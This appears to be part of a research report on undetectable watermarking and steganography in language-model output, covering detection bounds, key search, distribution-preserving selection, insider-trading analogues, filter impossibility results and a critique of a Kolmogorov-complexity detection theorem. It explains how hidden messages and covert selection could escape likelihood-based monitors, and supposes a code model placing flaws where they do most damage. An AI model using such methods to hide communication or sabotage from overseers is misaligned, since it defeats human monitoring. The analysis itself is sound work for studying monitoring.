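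Theorem 10 therefore concerns the surprisal of individual answers. If a sound scheme marks a non-negligible share of answers that have at most t bits of surprisal, a tester can detect the scheme using a number of queries that grows exponentially with t. Each of these answers has a probability of at least 2^(−t), so there are at most 2^t of them. The tester sends the same prompt many times to the original model and to the suspect one, and compares how often each answer appears. The detector flags some of these answers often in marked output but almost never in ordinary output, so their frequencies must differ. With t = 10, there are at most 1,024 answers to count, and a few hundred thousand queries would give good estimates. With t = 128, the test would need more queries than anyone could send.

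Low surprisal also limits how rare false alarms can be, even if the operator doesn't care who notices the watermark. Suppose the detector flags any given text with probability at most one in a million when the key is random. At most 1,024 answers have 10 bits of surprisal or less, so the flagged ones among them can make up at most about 0.1% of the model's output.

These limits apply to marks, not payloads. Each of Alice's two wordings has only one bit of surprisal, but her choice between them can safely carry a one-bit payload if she uses a fresh secret bit. Bob already knows there is a payload, and he uses a counter to determine which secret bit to use.

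*Upper and Lower Bounds on Black-Box Steganography* (Dedić, Itkis and colleagues, 2008) shows that with such a counter, low entropy causes decoding errors but does not expose the sender. Without a counter, the warden's advantage over n texts carrying one bit each is at most about 4n² × 2^(−h), where h is the surprisal of the most probable text. Keeping this bound below one in a million over 1,000 texts requires h to be about 42 bits.

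A user who can specify how an answer begins can exploit the lack of entropy in single tokens to remove any undetectable watermark. The watermark has to leave the probabilities of the next token almost unchanged, because a tester could otherwise detect it by estimating them from repeated queries. The user can therefore request one token, append it to the specified opening, and repeat until the answer is complete. Christ and colleagues prove that the resulting text is statistically almost identical to unmarked text. At GPT-4's 2023 prices, an 8,000-token answer would have cost about $960 this way, instead of $0.48.

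### Marking text with about one bit per token

Most watermarks that survive editing need far more entropy than chat models provide. According to *Can We Watermark Low-Entropy LLM Outputs?* (Mazor, Morgan and Pass, 2026), earlier schemes require a constant share of tokens to have surprisal on the order of the logarithm of the vocabulary size, which is about 17 bits for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. The paper's scheme requires only that a constant share of the tokens in a long enough stretch have one bit of surprisal each.

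The scheme uses a secret random function that assigns 0 or 1 to every token. At each position, the program draws two tokens from the model. If both have the same value, it publishes one at random. Otherwise, it publishes the one whose value matches the next bit of a pseudorandom codeword. That bit looks like a coin toss to an observer, so the published token looks like an ordinary draw. When the next token is equally likely to be either of two, the published token's value matches the codeword 5/8 of the time on average, as in the rejection sampling of Hopper and colleagues. The code has to correct the mismatches.

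The mark survives if an attacker replaces any constant share of the tokens below one half, at random positions. This holds even if the attacker chooses a set of synonyms for every word in advance. The proof relies on the same assumptions as Christ and Gunn's code. Proving that the mark also survives random deletions requires a further assumption about the pattern of errors.

If every token is a fair choice between two words, no scheme can survive an attacker who can change up to half the tokens and choose which ones. Such an attacker can turn any text into at least half of all possible texts. Either the detector misses at least one of these, and the attacker can use it to evade detection, or it flags them all and therefore flags at least half of all random texts.

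Mazor and colleagues show that such text can be marked in principle, but their proof requires impractically long texts. Suppose a tenth of the tokens have one bit of surprisal and the attacker replaces 40% of all tokens. The proof then requires a code that works with up to 49.94% of its bits wrong. With a security parameter of 128, it also requires a text long enough for 128 codewords.

### Trying every key

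If the operator of an undetectable watermark published the key, anyone could run the detector and distinguish the marked model from the original, although the answers would be no worse for users who ignored the watermark.

Lemma 4 in Christ and colleagues' paper shows that an observer with unlimited computing power can detect any sound watermark whose key has a bounded length, even if the operator reveals nothing. The observer collects answers from the original model and the suspect one, then runs the detector on all of them with every possible key. If the suspect model is marked, the detector will probably, with some key, flag many of its answers but few of the original model's.

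The search needs little text. Suppose the key has 128 bits, the right key flags half of all marked answers, and every key flags at most one in a million unmarked answers. Forty answers are then enough. The right key flags at least ten of forty marked answers more than 99.9% of the time, while the chance that any of the 2¹²⁸ keys flags ten or more of forty unmarked answers is less than one in a trillion.

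In general, the number of answers an observer needs grows only polynomially with the length of the key, but the computing time grows exponentially. At a trillion keys per second, trying every 128-bit key would take about 10¹⁹ years. The texts contain the evidence, and only the computing time needed to find it protects the sender. An observer could store the texts and test them later if someone finds a faster attack on the pseudorandom function.

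When an operator reuses a short key over many texts, the texts together therefore do not follow the base distribution exactly, and only the computational guarantee remains. Christ and colleagues note that their construction could match the base distribution exactly for a limited number of answers if a long list of single-use random values replaced the pseudorandom function. *Efficient Steganography with Provable Security Guarantees* (2009) describes a similar one-time scheme based on rejection sampling. Its key length is roughly proportional to the payload length, plus a term that grows with the logarithm of the number of possible messages. For longer payloads, the scheme stretches a short random seed.

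Even the computational guarantee fails if the seed is too short. Mächtle, Sander and colleagues (2026), in *Steganography Without Modification*, showed that an exhaustive search can find a 32-bit sampling seed in seconds. A 128-bit key has 2⁹⁶ times as many possible values.

### Senders who can only sample

When a sender can draw texts from the model but can't see their probabilities, Dedić and colleagues prove that a secure and reliable scheme needs at least about 2^w/(2e) draws for every text that carries w bits, where e is about 2.718. This lower bound doubles with each extra bit, and for 20 bits it is about 193,000 draws. It is slightly looser than Hopper and colleagues' bound but covers a wider class of schemes.

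The proof first considers a sender who sends only texts they have drawn. If the sender makes N draws in total for a sequence of n texts, they can choose from at most N!/(n!(N − n)!) sequences. Most of the 2^(nw) possible payloads need a sequence of their own, so N must be at least about n2^w/e for most payloads.

A sender who tries to avoid this by making up a text risks being caught, because someone who knows the channel only through samples can't be sure that it would ever produce that text. If only half of all possible texts occur in the channel, and the sender can't predict which, a warden who knows the channel will catch an invented text at least half the time. The proof constructs channels for which an efficient warden can make this check but an efficient sender can't.

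Spreading the payload over more texts takes far fewer draws. Sending one bit in each of twenty texts, for example, takes only about 40 draws in total. A sender who knows the probabilities can avoid repeated draws by using a coupling and running the model once per token. The bound also does not apply to Pang and Bai's method, because the sender and receiver can repeat any draw by reusing its seed.

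### When the sampler is wrong about ordinary text

The proofs show that stegotexts look like the sampler's output, which protects the sender only if that output looks like ordinary text. Lysyanskaya and Meyerovich (2006), in *Provably Secure Steganography with Imperfect Sampling*, studied a sender whose sampler considers only the last few messages of a conversation. They proved that any test that distinguishes the sampler from the real channel also detects the hidden payload, with almost the same advantage. The warden can therefore look for the sampler's mistakes without knowing anything about the steganography. Conversely, if no efficient test finds mistakes, the scheme remains secure.

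A small sampling error can make hidden messages detectable even when the channel has plenty of entropy. Lysyanskaya and Meyerovich constructed such a channel, in which each message depends on a fixed number of earlier ones. If the sampler uses one too few of those earlier messages, an efficient warden will almost certainly detect any attempt to send a payload. The proof relies on the standard cryptographic assumption that discrete logarithms are hard to compute.

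Image steganography once failed for a similar reason. People hid payloads in the lowest bit of each pixel's value because those bits looked random, until researchers showed that they were strongly correlated with the highest bits.

In 2006, Lysyanskaya and Meyerovich knew of no naturally occurring source that a program could sample accurately given everything that came before. A language model's own text can be sampled this way, but the sender must use the same model and settings that the observer treats as normal. For example, the entropy figures for stories and science questions come from samplers that discard improbable tokens. If these tokens had a total probability of 5% at each step under the full model, a 200-token text from that model would contain none of them only about once in 28,500 times. An observer who expected the full model could therefore detect the truncation in a single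 text, whether or not the text carried a payload.

Testing against the wrong model has the same effect. Text that carried a payload while perfectly preserving Llama's distribution would still fail the DMAP test as a sample from Mistral, just as ordinary Llama text did.

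## Which kinds of optimisation can hide this way

If a sender meets all these requirements, no likelihood test can detect the selection. For the same reason, the sender cannot make the texts better at any goal that an observer could measure from the texts alone. The sender can only create a hidden connection between the texts and something the observer lacks, such as a key, a payload or a private forecast.

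The cryptographic papers prove the steps of this argument for watermarks and hidden messages. Extending them to optimisation in general is an inference. The worked figures below were derived for this report, except those attributed to a named paper.

### The argument, premise by premise

One premise is that the detector's verdict depends only on the prompt, the text, the base model's probabilities and any randomness the detector itself uses. The base model computes those probabilities from the prompt and the text, so they add no information about how the text was chosen. The premise covers every likelihood test described so far, as well as trained classifiers and human readers. It excludes detectors with access to the key, the program that chose the text, or information about what happened after the text appeared.

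The other premise is that, for each prompt, the selected texts follow the base model's distribution when averaged over the key. Matching the distribution across all prompts combined is not enough. Suppose a base model recommends each of two phones half the time, whoever asks. A selector recommends one phone to every user who mentions being over sixty, and the other phone to everyone else. If half the users mention it, each phone still gets half the recommendations, but an observer who sorts the responses by prompt will notice the pattern.

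For a given prompt, the texts have the same distribution with and without selection, so any detector raises the alarm equally often in both cases. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues, 2026) reaches the same conclusion for hidden messages, using total variation distance and assuming an auditor with unlimited computing power.

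When the observer sees many texts, the selection has to preserve their joint distribution. *Analyzing and Evaluating Unbiased Language Model Watermark* (2025) proves that no unbiased watermark can preserve the model's distribution perfectly under unlimited queries. With a short key, only the computational version of the argument holds, in which an efficient detector has at most a negligible advantage.

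### Why no measurable score can improve

Let g(x) be any score for a text x, such as its length, its surprisal or its rating from a panel of readers. The average score is Σₓ p(x) g(x) for the base model and Σₓ q(x) g(x) after selection. If q(x) = p(x) for every text, these averages are equal. The spread of the scores and the share of texts above any threshold are also unchanged, because they too are averages of functions of the text.

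The same holds for the consequences of a text. Suppose a customer who reads description x buys the kettle with probability b(x). If the customer's decision doesn't depend on the key, average sales are Σₓ q(x) b(x), the same as for the base model. A perfectly hidden selection can therefore affect the world only through someone who shares the key, or through a circumstance that the selector knew about and used in choosing the text.

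*Credible Persuasion* (Lin and Liu, 2022) contains an economic counterpart to this result. Lin and Liu study a sender who announces a rule for issuing messages, such as a school's rule for awarding grades. Outsiders can't check whether the school follows the rule, but they can see how many students get each grade. Lin and Liu call the rule credible if the school can't gain by changing who gets which grade while keeping those numbers fixed. When the sender's payoff depends only on how people respond to the messages, and not on the facts behind them, every rule is credible, because the same messages produce the same responses.

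In the computational case, the averages can differ, but not noticeably. Any efficiently computable score between 0 and 1 can be turned into a detector that raises the alarm with probability equal to the score. Its alarm rate is then the average score. If selection raised that average from 0.60 to 0.65, the detector would have an advantage of 0.05 on a single text, which undetectability rules out. Christ and colleagues apply this reasoning to the quality of watermarked text, with the added condition that the measure of quality must not depend on the key.

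The score needs a fixed upper limit. Suppose one text has a base probability of 2⁻¹²⁸ and scores 2¹²⁸ points, while all others score zero, so the average score is 1. A selector that doubled the probability of that text would double the average, but no observer would see enough texts to notice. With an upper limit of B points, the average can change by at most B times the detector's advantage.

The score also has to be efficiently computable. Whether code passes its tests and whether an answer matches an exam key both qualify, because a program can check them. Ratings from a panel of readers also qualify, provided that people can't break a pseudorandom function by reading. A sender who uses an undetectable scheme therefore can't also make the texts noticeably more persuasive, more accurate or funnier.

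### How quickly an open change shows

Suppose the kettle company wants its descriptions to mention an extended warranty. The base model mentions one in 1% of descriptions, and selection raises this to 50%. Merging texts into groups can't increase the KL divergence, so the divergence between the full distributions is at least the divergence for the simple question of whether the warranty appears:

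0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.01) + 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.99) ≈ 2.82 − 0.49 = 2.33 bits per response.

The divergence is exactly this large if selection leaves the relative probabilities within each group unchanged. A check on surprisal could then miss the change entirely if descriptions with and without a warranty have similar surprisal, but an observer who counts warranties needs only a handful of responses to detect it.

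| Responses | Mentions needed for an alarm | False alarms under the base model | Selected batches caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 1 in 1,020 | 81% |
| 10 | 3 | 1 in 8,800 | 94.5% |
| 20 | 5 | 1 in 730,000 | 99.4% |

The observer does not have to guess in advance that the company cares about warranties. With twenty responses, they could check 1,000 events that each have a base rate of 1%, and the chance of any false alarm would still be at most about 1 in 730. If the event is not on the list, the selection escapes notice, but only because the observer did not think to check for it. An undetectable scheme protects the sender much more, because it does not noticeably change the probability of any event that can be checked efficiently.

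### Two ways to pick one text in 1,024

The kettle company picked its winner by an open score, sales. With n candidates, this method is called best-of-n, and a short calculation gives its KL divergence from the base model. Give each text a rank between 0 and 1, equal to the share of base-model texts that score lower. If ties are negligible, the rank of an ordinary sample is uniform between 0 and 1. All n candidates rank below u with probability uⁿ, so the winner's rank has density nuⁿ⁻¹. Its divergence from the uniform distribution, in natural logarithms, is

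∫₀¹ nuⁿ⁻¹ ln(nuⁿ⁻¹) du = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

For n = 1,024 this is 5.93, or about 8.6 bits.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that this formula is only an upper bound on the divergence for language models, though many papers had given it as the exact value. In their counterexample, a model has two equally likely outputs, one of which scores higher. The divergence can't exceed 1 bit however many candidates the selector draws, while the formula's value grows without limit.

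The formula is accurate when the candidates rarely repeat. If no text has a probability above δ, the error is at most 2n(n − 1)δ, again in natural logarithms. If even the most probable kettle description has 50 bits of surprisal, the error with 1,024 candidates is less than two billionths.

A large divergence also makes best-of-n useful. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) uses inequalities that limit how much the average score can rise for a given KL divergence. If the score is normally distributed under the base model, the limit is √(2D) standard deviations, where D is the divergence measured in natural logarithms. No gain is therefore possible when D is zero. At D = 5.93, the limit is 3.44 standard deviations, and the best of 1,024 draws averages about 3.25.

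Now suppose the company uses equally strong selection to send a payload of 10 bits. It redraws descriptions until a secret hash function gives the right 10 bits, as in the simplest watermark of Christ and colleagues. Someone who knows the hash function and the payload would see a divergence of about 10 bits.

An observer who does not know the payload sees an average over all 1,024 possible payloads, which are equally likely if the company encrypts them. Let P(v) be the total base probability of all texts whose hash is v. A text x with this hash appears only when the payload is v, which happens with probability 1/1,024, and the company then picks it with probability p(x)/P(v). Its overall probability is therefore

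q(x) = p(x) / (1,024 × P(v)).

If every hash value had a total probability of exactly 1/1,024, this would equal p(x). A random hash function only comes close. With about a million equally likely texts, each hash value would get 1,024 of them on average, give or take 32. This 3% variation produces an average divergence of about 0.0007 bits. For the kettle descriptions, the divergence would be less than a trillionth of a bit.

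Reusing the hash function without a counter adds a further risk if the observer knows or chooses the payloads, and larger payloads increase it. By the formula of Dedić and colleagues, hiding 10 bits in each of 1,000 texts requires the most probable text to have about 60 bits of surprisal, compared with 42 for one-bit payloads.

Unlike the hash function, which assigns each text to a single payload, a coupling can split a text's probability between several. This removes the unevenness, so every payload gets exactly 1/1,024. The sender's security is then perfect, but the receiver may be unsure which payload a shared text stands for.

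| | Best of 1,024 by an open score | Match to a secret 10-bit value |
|---|---|---|
| Average draws | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| Divergence if the observer knows the score, or the hash function and payload | 8.6 bits | About 10 bits |
| Divergence if the observer does not know them | 8.6 bits | Almost 0, or exactly 0 with a coupling |
| Change in the average open score, if normally distributed | About 3.25 standard deviations | None that an efficient test could notice |
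| What the sender gains | A better text | 10 bits delivered to the receiver |

The divergence is still 8.6 bits for an observer who doesn't know the open score, because the same texts win every time. A secret score that changed with every text would avoid this divergence, but winning would then mean something only to someone who knew the current score.

### Choosing with private knowledge

Selection can be hidden without cryptography. Suppose a base model recommends one of two shares, A or B, each half the time. Each week one of the shares rises, and on public information both are equally likely to. An informed model knows which share will rise and always recommends it. It still recommends each share half the time, and if the weeks are independent, its recommendations look like a series of fair coin tosses.

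No test on the recommendations alone can distinguish the informed model from the base model. Yet the informed model's clients pick the right share every week instead of about half the time. Because of the selection, each recommendation contains one bit of information about the future price. An observer who later compares the recommendations with the prices can easily detect this, since twenty correct picks in a row would happen by luck only about one time in a million.

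Hiding reduces accuracy more when the base model's recommendations don match how often each share rises. Suppose that A is the riser in 60% of weeks, but the base model recommends it in half. Always picking the riser would mean recommending A in about 240 of 400 weeks instead of 200, a difference of four standard deviations. To keep the original distribution, the informed model must sometimes recommend the wrong share. It can recommend A in five-sixths of the weeks when A rises, and B in all the others. It then recommends A exactly half the time and is right in 90% of weeks, so perfect concealment lowers its accuracy by ten percentage points.

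Traders with inside information face the same problem. In a standard economic model, an insider knows an asset's true value, other traders buy and sell at random, and a market maker sets the price after seeing only the total demand. *Insider trading in discrete time Kyle games* (2023) calls the insider's strategy inconspicuous if total demand has the same distribution as the random traders' demand alone.

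*Point process bridges and weak convergence of insider trading models* (Cetin and Xing, 2012) constructs such a strategy for an asset whose final value is either 0 or 1. The insider places orders of the same size as everyone else's and cancels some of the random traders' orders by taking the other side at the same moment, using private random numbers to decide when to do so. The order flow looks exactly like random trading, but total demand ends above a certain threshold if and only if the asset is worth 1.

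The market maker in this model assumes that an insider is present and adjusts the price accordingly, so the private information gradually leaks into the price. A market maker who was unsure whether there was an insider could not find out from the order flow alone, but could by comparing total demand with the asset's final value. Without an insider, total demand would end on the correct side of the threshold only by chance.

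Lin and Liu's main example shows how someone can exploit such a dependence against the people who rely on the messages. A dealer has good cars (30%) and bad cars (70%), and promises to give a pass mark to all the good ones and three-sevenths of the bad ones. Then 60% of cars pass and half of those are good, which is just enough for buyers to accept them. The dealer could instead fail every good car and pass six-sevenths of the bad ones. The pass rate would still be 60%, but every car sold would be bad, and the dealer would keep the good ones. In the paper's units, the dealer's average payoff would rise from 1.2 to 1.5 per car.

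Anyone who inspected the cars would discover the change. Even without an inspection, buyers who understand the dealer's incentives can protect themselves by ignoring the marks. Lin and Liu prove that no car then sells, because the dealer can't credibly convey any useful information. In their school example, by contrast, the school gains more from placing good students than weak ones, so it has no reason to swap them.

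A model that writes code could rearrange its mistakes in a similar way. If the base model leaves a certain flaw in 1% of programs, a selector could keep that rate while placing the flaws in the programs where they would do the most damage. An observer who only counts flaws would see nothing unusual. But an observer could also compare flaw rates across prompts, so to stay hidden, the selector would have to choose those programs using information that is not in the prompt.

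The amount of private knowledge also limits what such a selection can do. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* proves that a controller that observes a system can reduce the system's entropy further than the best controller that acts blindly, but the extra reduction is at most the information it gathers, in bits. In the even case with two shares, knowing which one will rise provides one bit, which removes the one bit of uncertainty about whether the recommendation succeeds. This does not limit how valuable the result can be. One bit about a share price can earn a fortune for someone with enough money to invest, and a short password can open an account of any size.

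### Goals that no efficient test can compute

If the distribution is exactly the base model's, the average of every function of the text is unchanged, including functions that no person could state, so it makes no difference whether an observer can describe the goal. The computational guarantee also covers goals that nobody has thought of, but only if some efficient program could measure them.

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that such goals can exist. They study filters that take a prompt and a response and are meant to block harmful responses. They show (Theorem 4) that for every language model there is a second model, with a similar running time, and a measure of harm such that the second model's outputs are harmful but no efficient filter can tell them from the first model's. This holds even if the filter has more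 computing time than the model.

The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. These puzzles are quick to make but slow to solve, even with many computers working in parallel. In outline, the second model's apparently random choices encode a puzzle, and the measure of harm depends on the solution. Anyone without enough time to solve the puzzle sees what looks like ordinary sampling. Harm depends only on the text, and average harm rises. This is compatible with the result on averages because no efficient program can compute the harm. An observer with unlimited computing power could detect the change.

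The theorem is weaker evidence about ordinary harms, because Ball and colleagues design the measure of harm in their proof to fit the model. They interpret that measure as the harm a response actually leads to in the world, and they note that filtering outputs is difficult only where harm is hard to judge. Their example is a business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending the exclusion of certain clients. Such a plan may be hard to assess, but the proof doesn't show that it is as hard as solving a time-lock puzzle, and a careful reader might well notice the problem.

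If the harm comes from the puzzle's solution, some person or machine must also spend the time needed to solve it. The text then depends on a receiver, as in steganography, but this receiver needs time instead of a key. If the world responded directly to the hidden solution, an observer could learn about the harm by watching what happened. Ball and colleagues similarly argue that in some situations, the only way to judge an action's harm is to carry it out.

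They acknowledge that the model they construct for a related theorem about prompts may behave in a contrived way, but they warn against dismissing such results. In 2016, for example, attackers stole more than $60 million through a weakness in Ethereum smart contracts that had once seemed purely theoretical. They conclude that filters outside a model can't guarantee its safety. For likelihood tests, it is enough that a detector with the prompt, the response and ample computing time can still miss a change in some property of the response.

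### When the model no longer matches its base

Another objection is that trained models rarely have the same distribution as their base model, whether or not they carry a hidden message, so the premise that the distribution is preserved seems false.

Suppose a likelihood test flags 1% of texts from the base model and 30% of texts from a trained version. Someone then hides messages in the trained version's output without changing its distribution. The test still flags 30% of texts. This is evidence of the training, which may have been innocent, but not of the messages. The KL divergence from the base model is the same with and without them. Comparing texts with the trained version instead does not help, because the texts with messages follow its distribution.

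The argument therefore applies to whichever model the sender starts from. Training a model openly towards a goal can still leave evidence of that goal. If training made the model mention warranties in half its answers, an observer could count the mentions, whether or not the same answers also carry hidden messages.

Detection is harder when the observer doesn't know what is normal. Anwar and colleagues argue that nobody has a trustworthy reference distribution for the reasoning of language models, because collecting examples of innocent reasoning would require already knowing which examples are innocent. Ordinary reasoning also differs a lot between models and training methods, so a standard based on one model may not suit another. If a sender's scheme changed the distribution slightly, observers might therefore attribute the change to training.

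But a sender who relies on this confusion has no proof of security. The proofs cover programs that follow a particular scheme, and they give no reason to expect that training would teach a model to follow one. An observer who later obtained the correct reference distribution could compare the stored texts with it and find the difference.

### Does carrying a message count as optimisation?

Whether a hidden message counts as optimisation depends on which outcome is measured. If the outcome is the text alone, one could argue that it doesn't, since the text carrying the message is no better than any other. When the text distribution is exactly preserved, these texts score the same as ordinary samples on the measure in *Measuring Optimization Power*, whatever the preference ordering. If the outcome is the receiver getting the intended payload, delivering a 10-bit payload takes 10 bits of optimisation,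 because it would match by chance only once in 1,024 times.

Anwar and colleagues point out that people rarely use steganography for its own sake. Simmons's prisoners want to escape, and the hidden message is useful only if it changes what they do. They therefore suggest giving the same text to the suspected receiver and to a trusted agent with similar abilities who doesn't know the code. If the text helps the receiver more than the trusted agent, it contains something that only the receiver can use. This test can work even when the steganography is perfectly secure.

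The method works only if the auditor can intercept the text and present it again, and can observe the response without allowing irreversible harm. The effect must also appear during the test, so a message that has no effect until a year later would pass.

Presenting the text again is essential because watching the receiver is not enough. In the example with two wordings and fresh secret bits, the wording is statistically independent of the payload and therefore of whether Bob brings the documents. An observer could record every announcement and all of Bob's decisions for years without finding a correlation. But if the observer secretly swapped the two wordings before an announcement reached Bob, Bob would do the opposite of what Alice intended.

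## Does a hidden message have to make a text less probable?

A distribution-preserving payload leaves the average surprisal of texts unchanged, but there is a plausible argument that no payload can do so. If two texts have the same meaning and only one carries a payload, that one seems to contain more information, so it should take longer to describe and a language model should assign it a lower probability. Shportko (2026) turns this argument into a theorem and tests it experimentally in *Kolmogorov Complexity Bounds for LLM Steganography and a Perplexity-Based Detection Proxy*.

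### Kolmogorov complexity

The theorem measures the information in a text x by its Kolmogorov complexity, K(x), which is the length in bits of the shortest program that, on some fixed computer, prints x and halts. A million zeros have low complexity, because a short loop prints them. A million coin flips almost certainly have a complexity of about a million bits, because no program much shorter than the list can print them. Changing the computer changes K(x) by at most a constant, written O(1). The conditional complexity K(x | y) is the length of the shortest program that prints x when given y. No program can compute K(x) for every x, so a practical test needs a substitute.

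Complexity belongs to a single text, whereas entropy belongs to a source. As Grünwald and Vitányi (2008) point out in *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity*, a source that can send only two messages has an entropy of at most one bit, however complex the two messages are. On average, the two measures are close for simple sources. *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness* (2021) give the relation for any distribution P that a program can compute:

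H(P) ≤ Σₓ P(x) K(x) ≤ H(P) + K(P) + O(1),

where H(P) is the entropy and K(P) is the length of the shortest program that computes P. For a language model, K(P) could be almost as large as the file that stores the model. But if the program that prints the text can call on the model, this term disappears, and average complexity equals entropy to within a constant.

### The theorem and its proof

Shportko considers an encoder that takes a covertext c and a payload m and produces a stegotext s with the same meaning. A fixed program can extract m from s. By the paper's definition, c and s have the same meaning if there is a description d from which a program of constant length can reconstruct each of them:

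K(c | d) = O(1) and K(s | d) = O(1).

The theorem states that

K(s) ≥ K(c) + K(m) − O(log n),

where n is the combined length of the two texts. The proof has six steps.

1. The extraction program recovers m from s. Since s and d are so closely related, one can also recover d from s, and then c from d. So s determines both c and m.
2. The encoder produces s from c and m.
3. The stegotext and the pair (c, m) therefore contain the same information, and K(s) equals K(c, m) to within O(log n).
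4. The complexity of the pair is K(c) + K(m | c), again to within O(log n).
5. The sender chose the payload independently of the covertext, so K(m | c) is at least K(m) − O(1).
6. Combining these results gives the theorem.

By this reasoning, an encrypted payload of 1,000 bits would add about 1,000 bits to the complexity of any text that carried it. Shportko proposes perplexity as a practical substitute for complexity. A language model can be used to compress a text to about as many bits as the text's surprisal, so the extra bits should appear as unlikely tokens.

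### The gap in the first step

No published reply to the proof appears to exist as of December 2026, and the objections below are this report's own analysis.

Step 1 requires a way to recover d from s, but the definition only provides a way to recover s from d. For example, many novels start with the same letter, so knowing the first letter isn't enough to recover the novel.

If the meaning doesn't have to be recoverable from the text, the definition allows any two texts to have the same meaning. Let d be a file that contains both texts. A short program can copy out either one, so a description of a kettle and a train timetable would count as having the same meaning. The theorem is then false. Suppose the covertext is 1,000 random bits, and the encoder discards it and sends the payload, another 1,000 random bits, unchanged. This meets the paper's conditions, but the stegotext has a complexity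 of about 1,000 bits, and the theorem requires about 2,000.

If we add the missing requirement that each text also determines d, then c determines d, d determines s, and s determines m. A program of constant length can therefore compute the payload from the covertext. Step 5 requires the payload to be independent of the covertext, so the payload's complexity is at most a constant. The theorem then holds only for payloads so small that it implies no increase. Hiding a payload requires many ways of expressing the same meaning, and the stricter definition leaves almost none.

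The proof does work if the receiver must recover the exact covertext as well as the payload. This is the aim of reversible data hiding, which is used mainly for images. *A Novel Reversible Data Hiding Scheme Based on Asymmetric Numeral Systems* (2023) describes one approach, which compresses the original file to make room for the payload. A typical sample from a language model has no redundancy for a compressor to remove, so a reversible payload would have to raise its surprisal. But Alice and Bob don't need to recover an original covertext, and most language-model schemes don't start from one.

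Ryabko and Ryabko's method hides a message in the order of the texts within each pair. The original order within 1,000 pairs of kettle descriptions holds up to 1,000 random bits. If the receiver doesn't need the original order, an encrypted payload can replace those bits without changing the total surprisal. Reordering longer blocks instead of pairs brings the payload size close to the entropy of the source.

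### Payload bits in place of random bits

The same replacement happens within a single text when the sender controls the sampling. A program can draw words from the toy weather model by tossing a fair coin and reading the results as bits: 0 gives "fine", 10 gives "cold", 110 gives "wet" and 111 gives "dull". Each word has its usual probability and takes 1.75 tosses on average, which equals the model's entropy in bits.

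Now Alice uses the bits of an encrypted payload instead of coin tosses. If the payload is 0100110, the words are "fine", "cold", "fine" and "wet". Their surprisals are 1, 2, 1 and 3 bits, which add up to 7, the length of the payload. Seven coin tosses with the same results would have produced the same words.

Shportko's formula adds the payload's information to the covertext's. In a sampler, the payload replaces random numbers that would otherwise have supplied the same information, so the total information stays the same. If the scheme preserves the distribution exactly, the average Kolmogorov complexity is also unchanged, because K(x) depends only on the text x.

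Hiding a message with a short key can even reduce the text's complexity. A 1,000-token sample from Llama-2-7b has about 3,500 bits of entropy. If the random numbers came from a physical source, a program with access to the model and prompt would need about that many bits to reproduce a typical sample. If Alice instead uses a 128-bit key to hide a very simple payload, such as 3,500 zeros, the program could reproduce the text from the key and a short description of the payload. No efficient test could exploit this difference without breaking the pseudorandom generator.

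This example also weakens the case for using perplexity as a substitute for K(x). Shportko assumes that, for every text x, a good model's average surprisal per token is close to K(x) divided by the number of tokens. But text that a program generates from a short key or seed can have high surprisal and very low complexity.

Measurements in *Efficient Provably Secure Linguistic Steganography via Range Coding* agree with the sampling argument. On GPT-2, the median perplexity was 81 without a payload and 83 with a payload of 5.93 bits per token. If the payload had added that many bits to the surprisal, perplexity would have risen about 61-fold, to nearly 5,000. On OPT-1.3b, the median was slightly lower with a payload (72.7) than without one (74.1). Three people who tried to identify the texts with payloads were right between 46.6% and 50.6% of the time across three models.

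### The complexity of the encoder

Complexity can also limit steganography through the size of the encoder, the program that hides the message. Ryabko and Ryabko (2009), in *Using Kolmogorov Complexity for Understanding Some Limitations on Steganography*, proved that for some sources of covertext, a perfectly secure encoder with a substantial payload must be enormous.

One such source outputs only half of all n-bit strings, selected with no pattern, and outputs each of them equally often. Its entropy is n − 1 bits, almost the maximum of n. But describing which strings are allowed takes about 2ⁿ bits, or roughly 10³⁰ for strings of 100 bits. Alice's program must never output a forbidden string, so it has to contain much of this information.

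The proof recovers the information from the encoder. It starts with every allowed string except those that carry a message beginning with 1. It then runs the encoder on these strings with messages that begin with 1, adds the outputs to the collection, and repeats until nothing new appears. If some allowed strings were missing at the end, the encoder could produce them only from other missing strings, and only when the message began with 1, which happens half the time. Perfect security would then require the probability of the missing strings to equal half of itself, so it would have to be zero. The encoder can therefore regenerate a large part of the list of allowed strings. If the payload is a fixed share of the text's length, the encoder's size must grow exponentially with that length.

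A secret key helps only if it is exponentially complex, and so does choosing among several covertexts only if the number drawn is exponentially large. Ryabko and Ryabko think that human writing and photographs may be sources of this kind. Text from a language model is not, because the model is a program that computes the probabilities, and its size does not grow with the length of the text.

### An experiment with colours

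Shportko tested the theorem's prediction on a scheme that hides three bits in each sentence. The bits select one of eight colours, and Claude Sonnet 4 rewrites the sentence to suggest that colour without naming it. In the paper's example, a sentence about finishing a project uses the word "bloodshed" to suggest red. A separate model identified the right colour for 95.7% of sentences.

Each of the 300 entries contained one to six sentences from the science-fiction novel *The Three-Body Problem*. Shportko gave each entry a Binoculars score, which divides a text's average surprisal under the model Falcon-7B by a measure of how much that model's predictions differ from those of its instruction-tuned version. The division is meant to correct for texts that are hard to predict whatever their origin. The mean score was 1.649 for the encoded entries and 1.338 for their paraphrases. A paired test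 gave t = 5.11, so a difference this large would occur by chance less than once in a million times. The paraphrase scored lower than the encoded entry in 63.3% of pairs.

This is good evidence that paraphrasing lowered the scores, but weak evidence for the theorem. Shportko compared the encoded entries with paraphrases of them and reports no scores for the original sentences. Paraphrasing also did not fully remove the payload, since the decoder still identified the right colour 54.8% of the time, compared with 12.5% by chance. A language model's paraphrase may also be more predictable than its source, whether or not the source carries a payload.

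The payloads were too small for the theorem to predict anything, because each entry carried between 3 and 18 bits and the theorem's error term is proportional to log n. For two 100-character sentences at 8 bits per character, log₂ n is about 11.

Three bits per sentence are also too few to explain such a large shift. In a 20-token sentence, they amount to 0.15 bits per token. By Shportko's formula, this would change the score by 0.31 only if the denominator were about 0.5 bits per token, or about 1.4 effective choices per token. Literary prose is much less predictable than that. The unusual wording needed to suggest a colour is the more likely cause.

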